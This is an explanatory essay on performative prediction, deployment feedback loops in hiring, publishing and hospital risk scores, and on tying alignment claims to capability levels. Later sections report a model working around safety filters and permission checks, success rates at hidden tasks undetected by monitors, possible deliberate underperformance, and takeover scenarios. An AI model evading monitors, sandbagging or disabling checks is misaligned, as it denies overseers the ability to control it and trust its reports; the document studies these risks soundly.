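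That conclusion depends on the model having the same influence on every series. If *e* is 1.0 for the better series and 1.3 for the other, they settle at 20 and 25, which reverses the ranking. Hardt's formulas for uneven influence allow for this. The stable signal also isn't necessarily the intended goal, because people might watch a series for 10 minutes without any promotion and regret it.

A developer can also measure the influence directly. In the first row of the earlier table, the prediction rises by 10 and then by 5, so *e* is 5/10, or 0.5. The developer can then calculate the stable prediction of 20 without retraining again. This works only if the influence stays constant between rounds.

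A similar loop arises when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. In Hardt's analysis, if each training set is 90% text from the latest model and 10% fresh human text, every round reduces the model's difference from human text by a tenth, leaving about a tenth of it after 22 rounds. If developers instead keep all the old data and each addition to the pool is 10% fresh, reaching that point takes roughly ten billion rounds. The analysis assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it leaves out the random errors that can make models trained on their own output lose rare kinds of text.

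### Systems that gain by changing their own inputs

A news service can predict clicks more accurately by getting better at predicting its current readers or by attracting readers who are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues call the change in readers *auto-induced distributional shift*, another name for deployment-induced shift. Such a shift can be desirable, as when a collision alarm makes drivers brake and so prevents the collisions it warns of. The shift becomes a problem when the designers wanted better predictions of their existing readers, but the system gains accuracy by changing who those readers are or what they like.

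Whether a system exploits such a shift depends on how people train it as well as on what they reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a learner that predicts two random numbers, both averaging zero. Predicting zero for each minimizes the current error, but predicting more than 0.5 for one makes the other perfectly predictable in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives a total squared error of 2, while predicting just over 0.5 for the one that controls the other gives about 1.25. Ordinary training adjusts only for the current error, so the learner predicted zero for both.

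Adding *population-based training*, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best, often changed the result. A learner that happens to make its future easier scores well later and gets copied. The measure of performance was the same as before, and no learner had to plan ahead. In a second task, agents could give up reward now for more reward in the next round. Q-learning, another common method, led to the same unwanted behaviour in three of five runs, even without selection among learners.

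Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news service in which showing an article increases readers' interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see tend to leave. Population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also caused larger changes in readers' interests and in the mix of readers. Typically, only one type of reader remained after a few hundred steps. The extra shift appeared only among learners with accuracy above 60%, and below that level population-based training caused less shift than ordinary training. This is some evidence that a learner must be fairly capable before it can exploit its influence, although the researchers built that influence into the simulation.

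They also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that a learner would not benefit from the changes it had made. This nearly eliminated the behaviour in most of the simple tests but did not work well in the news simulation.

### How the two theories differ

Perdomo says the problem he studies is central to the Lucas critique. Both theories concern people who respond to the use of a model, but they make different assumptions about that response.

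| | Lucas critique | Performative prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Who reacts | Households and firms that form expectations about policy | Anyone whom the predictions affect, including the institutions that act on them |
| What stays fixed | Preferences and technology | The data that each model produces |
| What the user of a model should do | Model people's decisions | Retrain, or learn how the data respond |
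| Whether anyone must intend to game the model | No | No, though the theory also covers gaming |

Workers who ask for higher wages when they expect inflation only want to protect their pay, and borrowers who default because of a high interest rate aren't trying to mislead the bank. Penalties for cheating would not prevent either failure, but they could help with the applicants in Hennessy and Goodhart's model, who deliberately alter their measurements.

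Lucas asked why people respond as they do, so that economists could predict the response to a policy nobody had tried. Perdomo and colleagues don't need to know why people respond, so they can treat drivers, borrowers and police forces in the same way. But they assume that using the same model always produces the same data. The inflation example breaks that assumption, because a policy of 6% inflation gives 3% unemployment in the first year and 5% once people expect it. A developer who measured people's first response to a model and treated it as permanent would make the mistake Lucas described. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe extensions in which the data take time to respond. Retraining can still converge there under conditions that limit how strongly the data respond, but a developer can't confirm from a short trial that those conditions will hold once people have had time to adapt.

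## Measured cases in which deployment broke a useful correlation

A deployed system can undo correlations in its own training data. For example, doctors who act on a risk score change the patient records that will train its next version. A system can also undo correlations that other people rely on. If language models make cover letters uninformative, employers lose a way to judge applicants, but the models' developers see no error in their own data and have no reason to retrain. The best field evidence so far comes from job applications.

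### Tailored job applications

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price. Their data cover about 61,000 job posts and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. The proxy was how well a proposal was tailored to the job. A language model scored this from 0 to 18 by answering nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the post. Proposals that nearly copied another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring.

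Before ChatGPT, tailoring was evidence of effort. When the same worker spent longer on a proposal, it usually scored higher for tailoring, and hired workers who had spent longer were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average proposal took about a minute and a half, so a writing tool had very little work to replace.

| Measure | Before ChatGPT | From late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
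| Average tailoring score | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut that helps an applicant as much as one standard deviation more tailoring | $26 | $15 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star job per extra point of tailoring | +1.7 percentage points | 0.0 |
| Change in that chance when time spent doubles, other things equal | +3.5 percentage points | +3.2 percentage points |

Effort still predicted good work almost as well as before, but tailoring no longer did. The later estimate for tailoring comes from only 1,659 hired workers, but its margin of error is about half a percentage point either way, so it clearly differs from the earlier 1.7. Proposals from the platform's own AI writing tool averaged 11.9 points, and the ones that took longer scored lower.

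Different people may have been applying in the later period, so Galdin and Silbert also compared each worker's scores over time. Scores were stable before ChatGPT and rose sharply in April 2023, when the platform introduced its own tool. Employers had already begun to adjust after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Three extra points used to raise an applicant's chance of being hired by 30–40%, but that advantage started shrinking after the release and fell to about 10% once the platform had its tool.

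The study has no comparison market without language models, so its argument depends heavily on this timing. Applications per job also rose from 29 to 63, so employers may have read each one less carefully. That could explain why they paid less attention to tailoring, but not why tailoring stopped predicting good work.

To estimate the effect of losing this signal, Galdin and Silbert fitted an economic model to pre-ChatGPT data, then simulated the market without written proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they were at a disadvantage when applicants could compete only on price and on visible records such as past ratings. Employers came out slightly ahead because average wages fell by 5%, so the change mainly hurt workers who had used proposals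 to show their ability.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, used a different design on the same platform. They compared changes in outcomes for workers with and without access to the AI tool, which removes trends that affect both groups equally. Access led to more tailored cover letters and more callbacks, and weaker writers' letters improved most. This design isolates the tool's effect on its users better than its effect on the market. If employers start to distrust tailored letters in general, workers in both groups lose, and the comparison can miss that loss.

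*Labor market signals*, accepted by the *Journal of Labor Economics* in 2026, found that language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not bring applicants more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardized passages that had little influence on recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models put more value on good letters written by people, but the study still concludes that letters became less informative.

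The economist Bo Cowgill, interviewed by empiricrafting in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, argues that when AI makes writing easier, it can hide differences in skill under some conditions and make them clearer under others. Suppose a skilled worker's letter scores 8 and an unskilled worker's scores 5. If AI raises both to 12, an employer can no longer tell the workers apart by their letters. If it raises them to 15 and 9, the gap grows from 3 points to 6. On Freelancer.com, weaker writers gained most, which is closer to the first case.

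### Finished papers as a sign of effort

arXiv, a free online repository of research papers, used to benefit from how long papers took to write. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, explains that there was a practical limit to how fast anyone could produce independent papers, and volunteer moderators restricted authors who went far above it. A finished paper was thus a proxy for a substantial amount of work. AI tools have made that limit uncertain, and on 1 October 2026 arXiv capped every author at two submissions a month as a stopgap.

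Submissions grew about 10% a year from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. At that pace they would have reached about 24,700 in September 2026. The actual figure was 40,363, and there were also almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators. A count of papers can't show how much of the excess comes from AI tools. Submissions to the artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold from September 2024 to September 2026, which could reflect interest in the subject as well as easier writing.

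These counts don't show that the average paper has become less valuable, either. According to 闻乐 (2026), writing for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, arXiv complained of thin papers with a narrow scope and of "salami papers", which slice one piece of research into several. Avasthi (2026), a critic of the cap, replies that researchers with AI tools can now get from a question to a result in days instead of months. If so, a paper could still be a reasonable proxy for a contribution to science even though it is no longer a proxy for months of work. The cap protects the moderators' time either way, but it doesn't make a paper a sign of months of work again, since an author can still write both of the papers allowed each month in an afternoon.

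### Risk scores and the patients they protect

A medical prediction can look wrong because doctors acted on it. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, the patient's blood pressure stays high enough, and the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* simulated this effect with a published model. The model's measured accuracy fell significantly as simulated doctors treated more of the flagged patients and the treatment became more effective, although it predicted what would have happened without the extra treatment just as well as before.

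Retraining a model on such records can make it perform worse. Akhil Vaid and colleagues used data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the use of models that predicted acute kidney injury and death, as ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023) reports. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* explains that retraining could help at first but then lead to further decline, because the new records no longer showed the original link between a patient's condition and the outcome.

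Using one model can also damage the data used to train another. If doctors use a sepsis model to prevent sepsis, they also prevent some of the deaths that would have followed, so a later model of mortality is trained on altered records. These simulated results show how the damage can happen, but not how often, because that depends on how real doctors respond, which a simulation has to assume.

Scotland has a real example of the same problem, though nobody has measured its size. The SPARRA score predicts whether a person will need an emergency hospital admission within a year. Its third version has been in use since about 2012 and covers almost the entire population. General practitioners can look up the scores and try to keep high-risk patients out of hospital. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* (Liley, Bohner and colleagues, 2024) describes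 the fourth version, built from records for 2013 to 2018, when doctors could already see the third version's scores.

Suppose 30% of a group of patients would need an emergency admission if nobody intervened, and that doctors who see a high score reduce this to 20%. The new version, trained on the reduced rate, estimates the risk at 20%. If it replaces the old one, doctors may give these patients less attention, and the rate could climb back toward 30%. Liley and colleagues suggest showing doctors the higher of the two scores, though this is slightly less accurate. In this example, doctors would still see 30%.

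The same effect makes it harder to compare the versions. Among the 50,000 people each version ranked as most at risk, the new version's list included about 4,000 more who were later admitted to hospital. The new version may be better, but if a doctor acted on the old score and kept a patient out of hospital, the comparison counts that patient as a mistake by the old version.

Liley and colleagues also report a null result. A model they trained on data from before May 2015 and never updated predicted admissions about as well in later years as it had at first. This is good evidence that the relationships in the records were stable over that period. It is little evidence about whether SPARRA had changed them, because SPARRA's third version was in use throughout and doctors never saw the test model's predictions.

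In field tests of other models, it is hard to separate the effects of deployment from those of other changes in a hospital. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* tested a model that predicts death after surgery and found a modest loss of accuracy in live use. However, the original data included outpatients, whereas the new test covered inpatients, and clinicians used the decision tool in only some cases. The loss may therefore not have been caused by anyone acting on the predictions.

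A model's accuracy can fall even when nobody uses it. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency department records from 2016 and 2017, then ran it on records from 2018 to 2023. Its predictions could not have affected those patients, but its performance fell, mainly between 2020 and 2022, during the COVID-19 pandemic. A hospital that had deployed the model in 2019 and compared its accuracy before and after might have blamed deployment for the decline. Showing the model's score to a randomly chosen half of doctors would separate the effect of deployment from the effect of other changes over time. Vaid recommends that hospitals at least keep track of which patients a model's predictions affected.

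### When good accuracy hides harm

A model can also stay accurate after deployment because its use causes harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven et al., 2023) gives a hypothetical example about radiotherapy for patients with advanced cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer of them because of the side effects, so it reserves radiotherapy for those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit most.

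Some made-up numbers show what happens to the model's accuracy. Suppose the two groups are equally large, and radiotherapy helps only patients with fast-growing tumours.

| | Six-month survival when everyone gets radiotherapy | Six-month survival when the model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| Chance that the model ranks a survivor above a non-survivor, with ties counted as half | 60% | 70% |

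Among patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more in every 100 die within six months, yet the model gets better at telling survivors from non-survivors. The opposite can happen when a score leads doctors to give high-risk patients an effective treatment. Those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the score appears less accurate because it has helped. Van Amsterdam and colleagues show that the same rise in accuracy can indicate harm or benefit, depending on whether doctors previously treated everyone or no one.

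Checking the predicted probabilities would show that something had changed, because the model still predicts 50% survival for a group in which only 30% survive. But the probabilities would also be wrong if the model had saved lives. In the setting that van Amsterdam and colleagues study, a model whose probabilities are right both before and after deployment has not changed any outcomes, so it was no use for deciding on treatment. Their proofs and numerical experiments show that such harm is possible, but not how common it is. To find out whether a score helps patients, a hospital has to compare outcomes with and without it.

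### A ranking that influences who gets hired

Freelancer.com also ranks each job's applications with an algorithm based mostly on workers' reputation and past performance on the platform. Employers are more likely to look at applications near the top, and the workers they hire can then earn ratings that raise their rank. A new ranking trained on past hires would partly reflect the effects of the old one, as in the news service that Krueger and colleagues simulated.

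Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest how large this influence may be. Before ChatGPT, a reputation one standard deviation higher was associated with the same hiring advantage as a $49 lower price when all applications were counted, but only a $28 lower price among applications that employers probably considered. Much of the apparent value of a good reputation may therefore have come from getting an application considered. Some of the difference comes from the method, because the researchers used reputation to estimate which applications employers had considered.

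After language models spread, the two figures rose to $78 and $46. Employers seem to have relied more on reputation as tailoring became less informative. That makes it harder for a capable newcomer to get a first job and start building a reputation. The study did not test whether the ranking became a worse guide to ability.

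## Claims of alignment tied to a level of capability

A claim that an AI system is aligned has to include how capable the system is. Similarly, a claim that a hospital score is accurate has to include how people use it, because a score that predicts well before doctors see it may predict badly afterwards. A *capability-indexed claim* says that a system serves a particular goal, up to a particular capability, in particular circumstances. Such a claim can be true of a system that pursues a proxy. For example, a head teacher who cares only about test scores serves learning as long as the answer sheets stay locked away, and anyone who knows about the lock can rely on that.

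A claim of alignment has to name a specific system because one network can be part of several systems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same network with different safeguards. When a filter flags a request to Fable 5.1 as a possible cyberattack, an older model usually answers instead, so Fable 5.1 gives an attacker no more help than the older model would. That claim does not cover Mythos 5.1, or Fable 5.1 after somebody gets past the filter.

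The goal named in a claim of alignment matters because a system can serve one goal and neglect another. In its monitoring, Anthropic found no long-term deception by Mythos 5.1, but the model was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. A claim tied to a level of capability also doesn't cover the model's successors, or the same model when it has more time or better tools, or when many copies of it work together.

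The circumstances exclude unfamiliar situations and much wider use. In fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses, Mythos 5.1 worked around a safety filter or a broken permission check, or started helper programs with the checks turned off. That rate would mean fewer than 10 cases in 100,000 responses, but could mean almost 100,000 in a billion. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) also describes the effectiveness of safeguards as often uncertain and as varying over time and between applications.

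"Up to this capability" is also a stronger condition than "at this capability". Suppose a maintenance system can choose among three jobs.

| Job | Proxy score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Careful repair | 1 | 1 |
| Quick fix | 2 | −5 |
| Full redesign | 3 | 3 |

A system that can do all three jobs picks the redesign, which is the best choice, but a weaker one that can't do the redesign picks the quick fix, which is the worst. If the proxy and the goal ranked all three jobs in the same order, weaker versions would be safe too, because they would choose from a subset of the same list. Neither fact lets us predict what a stronger system would pick if it had a fourth job to choose from.

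### When alignment was lost

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, argues in *ALBA* that "aligned" has no meaning apart from what a system can do. ALBA is Paul Christiano's proposal for building capable AI in steps. A human, B₀, trains a limited agent, A₁, to do what they want. More time or computing power turns A₁ into a stronger agent, B₁, which trains the next agent, A₂, and so on. Each new agent should be as well aligned as the one that trained it.

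Armstrong imagines a reward *r* that fits human happiness perfectly in ordinary life and in the few unusual situations people can think of. If people don't look for stranger test cases, they can at best hope that the agents' rewards approach *r*. Eventually some agent Aₙ is powerful enough to take over, and its trainer doesn't object because both have the same objective. Aₙ then pushes the world far outside ordinary life and maximizes *r* there, probably with disastrous results. The disaster comes from greater capability, without any change in the agents' goal.

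Armstrong gives three answers to when alignment was lost. On a behavioural definition, it was lost at Aₙ, the first agent to do harm. On a motivational definition, it was lost at A₁, which pursued *r* instead of what people want, even if everything it did was good. In a third sense, it was lost at B₀, the human, who could be blamed for never having considered life outside ordinary circumstances.

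Christiano replied that "aligned" at a given capacity can mean that an agent is doing its best to do what people want. By this definition, alignment was lost at the first agent that could see that maximizing *r* would conflict with human interests and still gave *r* to its successor, because that agent wasn't doing its best for people. If no agent could see the conflict, the failure was one of competence. Christiano also meant the definition to cover every input, including strange ones.

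Christiano conceded that a trained system may generalize catastrophically to situations it has never encountered, and Armstrong replied that this probably summed up his own objection. Christiano countered that such failures could happen even with the correct reward, which would make them a separate problem of reliable machine learning.

Armstrong is right about the behavioural sense of "aligned" and about any claim that rests on a fixed reward. He doesn't show that the motivational sense is empty, since a person can try to help a stranger without knowing everything the stranger wants. But as with the two head teachers, we can't tell from an agent's good conduct in ordinary life whether it is trying to help or pursuing *r*.

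### Robustness to scale

In *Robustness to Scale*, Scott Garrabrant asks whether an AI design would still work, or at least fail gracefully, if the AI's capabilities changed.

A design is robust to scaling up if it doesn't depend on the system being too weak to cause trouble. Suppose designers reward an AI for one thing and add restrictions so that the best way to achieve it has a side effect they want. A stronger AI finds a way around the restrictions, and the side effect disappears. Garrabrant suggests checking designs for this failure by imagining that the AI fully maximizes whatever it is optimizing, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell do in their theorems.

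Alignment is robust to scaling down if it does not depend on the system being powerful enough. Garrabrant's example is an AI that makes many stacked predictions of people's judgements and acts only as the predicted people would approve. Perfect predictions would keep its actions to those that people would actually approve, but errors accumulate. If each of 100 stacked predictions is right 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, all of them are right about 90% of the time. If each is right 99% of the time, all of them are right about 37% of the time. A claim that such a system is aligned therefore needs to specify a minimum capability as well as a maximum.

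A design can also depend on its parts being about equally powerful. For example, one part might suggest plans while another checks them for problems. If only the first part improves, it may find plans that exploit the second part's weaknesses. Garrabrant uses the term "robustness to relative scale" for the ability to withstand such an imbalance. In the checklist experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues, a small example of this problem, policies exploited a weak verifier far more than a strong one.

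Garrabrant is very worried about any proposal that doesn't seem strongly robust to scale, because he expects large gains in capability to come quickly. But he accepts that people may have to depend on less robust systems and be careful not to push them too far. They would then be relying on a claim of alignment that holds only up to some level of capability, and would need to know what that level is.

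### Whether the problem changes with capability

AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris thinks colleagues often talk past each other because some have in mind systems less capable than people, others systems about as capable, and others systems far more capable. He thinks the alignment problem differs across these levels. A vastly superhuman system would be easier to align in some ways, because it would understand human values well and could probably explain its own beliefs, if people could get it to answer honestly. But it might also gain influence through plans that nobody else understands, or think in concepts that people can't grasp, which would make alignment harder.

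One reply was that the core of the problem is the same at every level of capability. An alignment failure occurs when a system could have given someone what they wanted but gave them something else. This applies to both Google Maps and a superintelligence, and the only difference is how much damage the failure does. On this view, keeping an AI close to the situations it was trained on may make it safe without making it better aligned, while progress on alignment lets people use more capable systems at the same level of safety. Shlegeris thought this was a reasonable definition, though not one everybody uses, and still saw interesting differences between levels of capability.

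Most of this disagreement is about what to call alignment. One commenter made a point more useful to developers, who thought weak and more capable systems had similar problems but needed different solutions. Having a person check a weak system's work at some strategic point is often enough, but this fails once the work is too difficult for that person to judge.

Another commenter doubted that very capable systems would automatically be competent enough to act safely. An AI might learn to do something dangerous before it learns to do it safely. Even if it judged risks better than any human, its judgment could still be too poor to safely handle the technology it was able to build.

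The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes solving alignment for particular systems from finding methods that are safe at every scale. He would call the problem solved if people had built superintelligent agents, avoided a takeover by them, and learned to get a significant part of their benefits. He would not require confidence that the same methods would work on the most intelligent system physics allows. He also thinks it is a mistake to require an AI that people would happily trust with unlimited power.

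That seems the right standard for most purposes, as long as people don't treat success with one system as permission to build the next. Carlsmith adds that an AI's motives are never the only thing that matters, because its surroundings determine what it could gain by seizing power and how likely it is to succeed. A claim of alignment can therefore stop being true even if the AI doesn't change, for example if people give it access to more of their computers.

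### Capability thresholds in a company's policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, links safety arguments to four thresholds.

| Threshold | What the AI could do | What a developer should argue |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use them | Individuals and small teams are not significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model |
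| New chemical or biological weapons | Replace the scarce experts whom a well-funded team would need | The same, to a standard that covers well-funded teams |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely | The AI will not do so |
| Automated research | Fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, leading research teams | Neither state-backed users nor malicious employees gain significant help, and the AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

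These are recommendations for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't commit to following all of them if its competitors don't. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz complains that the February 2026 rewrite broke promises many people had relied on, and that its basic design principle is flexibility.

The sabotage threshold depends on circumstances as well as capability, because it covers AI that people rely on heavily and that has extensive access to sensitive assets. Anthropic allows the first safety argument at this threshold to be simple and to rest mainly on what the AI can't do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, developers would add monitoring, restricted access and evidence that the AI has no tendency to deceive or sabotage. At the threshold for automated research, AI may have done much of the safety analysis itself, so Anthropic wants reviewers to consider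 whether it tampered with the evidence.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its models every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has already analysed in public. If a model used internally poses a significantly higher risk of sabotage or automated research than earlier models, Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis. Because the requirement for public releases depends on a gain in capability, Anthropic could wait until the next regular report to address a large increase in the use of an old model.

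An earlier version of the policy included a margin intended to let tests on one model also cover somewhat larger ones. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that some evaluations had not been designed to establish the required sixfold margin, and that its techniques did not allow confident predictions across a margin that large. It considered the danger minimal because capabilities were then improving fairly smoothly. By February 2026, Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that a new model had crossed the threshold for automated research, and the judgement had become more subjective than the company would have liked.

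### How the ratings moved

Anthropic first rated the risk from misalignment in its own models in a pilot report, which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote as practice for a threshold that no model had yet reached.

| Date | Models | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use in summer 2025 | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for earlier models |
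| June 2026 | Sonnet 5 | Very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Very low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low |

Some of these ratings rely on the models' limited ability. One of the main claims in Anthropic's February 2026 report was that its models had little capacity for hidden reasoning or long software tasks. Anthropic also considered whether the models could have distorted the evidence for this by deliberately underperforming.

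Other ratings rely on comparisons between models. Anthropic noted that Sonnet 5 did not advance the frontier of capability. The following month, it rated Opus 5 as very low risk partly because Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which already had that rating. This reasoning is sound if the abilities that matter for sabotage track overall ability, but they may not. Mythos 5.1 scored 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as Mythos Preview on LinuxArena, a test of carrying out hidden tasks without being noticed, but did no better than Mythos Preview on SHADE-Arena, a similar test.

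The LinuxArena results also illustrate the effect of relative scale. Mythos 5.1 succeeded undetected in 22% of attempts with extended reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Mythos Preview succeeded undetected in 15% in both settings, but against an older and weaker monitor. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 was not significantly better at undermining current oversight than Mythos Preview had been when it came into use. That conclusion applies to a particular pairing of model and monitor, and would need to be reassessed if either changed.

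Anthropic raised the rating from "very low" to "low" in August 2026 because it had become less certain, not because of a new capability. It had disclosed incidents in which its models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests, though it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating. New evidence about how models behave can therefore weaken a claim of alignment at a level of capability where the claim had seemed secure.

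Some of the documents state which risks or models they cover. Three days after publishing its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview, Anthropic clarified that certain passages concerned only failures similar to those it had found in that model, not all future alignment risks. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers Opus 4.6 and less capable models and explicitly excludes Mythos Preview. METR also thought a survey Anthropic had cited provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

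Tests can stop providing useful evidence just when it is most needed. A commentary on *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. When every new model scores near the maximum, a test can no longer show how far a model is from a threshold.

### Low risk now and high risk later

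In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at over 10%. According to Gaydio, he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low". He was concerned about superintelligence, which might arise when AI builds smarter versions of itself. He added that Anthropic has no plan yet for keeping such a system under human control, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

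The two judgements are consistent because they concern different levels of capability. If there were a 40% chance of superintelligence within ten years and a 30% chance that it would then kill everyone, the overall risk would be 12%, even if present models posed none. That month, Christiano warned that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment.

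Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and that no established field has a record of predicting one, so a figure like 10% suggests expertise that doesn't exist. This is a fair criticism of the number, but it has less force against the judgement about present models, which people can test and monitor. Hubinger's figure is about systems that nobody has built, and good results from present models bear on it only if there is some reason to think they carry over.

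### Carrying a claim to a more capable system

Developers could extrapolate from a series of models. If undesirable behaviour has become steadily rarer over several generations, it may well be rare in the next. This works only if behaviour does not change abruptly, but Pan and colleagues found agents whose true reward dropped suddenly at a particular network size.

A more direct method is to give a current model options it couldn't have found itself. For example, researchers could describe an exploit to a coding agent too weak to discover it, and see whether the agent uses it. This tests whether the agent is willing to use the exploit, separately from whether it can find it. If the agent declines, that is some evidence that a successor with similar training would also decline, even if it could find the exploit unaided. But researchers can describe only the exploits they have thought of, and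 an agent that recognizes the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Some checks work no matter how capable the system is. Carlsmith's example is factoring. Anyone can multiply 83 by 97 and confirm that the result is 8,051, even if a superintelligence proposed the factors. A claim that rests entirely on these checks needs no capability limit, but few tasks allow such checks. To judge a new cancer drug, people need trial data, which a capable system might falsify, so they also need some reason to trust the system that produced the data.

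Carlsmith hopes that people can extend such trust gradually, using AI systems they have good reason to trust to help them evaluate stronger ones. Every step adds some risk, so if each of ten steps independently has a 95% chance of preserving the claim, the claim holds through all ten only about 60% of the time. The systems may also share errors. In Armstrong's story, every agent approves of its successor, but the approval is worthless because they all have the same mistaken reward. A predecessor's approval is better evidence if the two systems learned from different data or by different methods, and if the predecessor has already caught flaws that researchers planted in other models.
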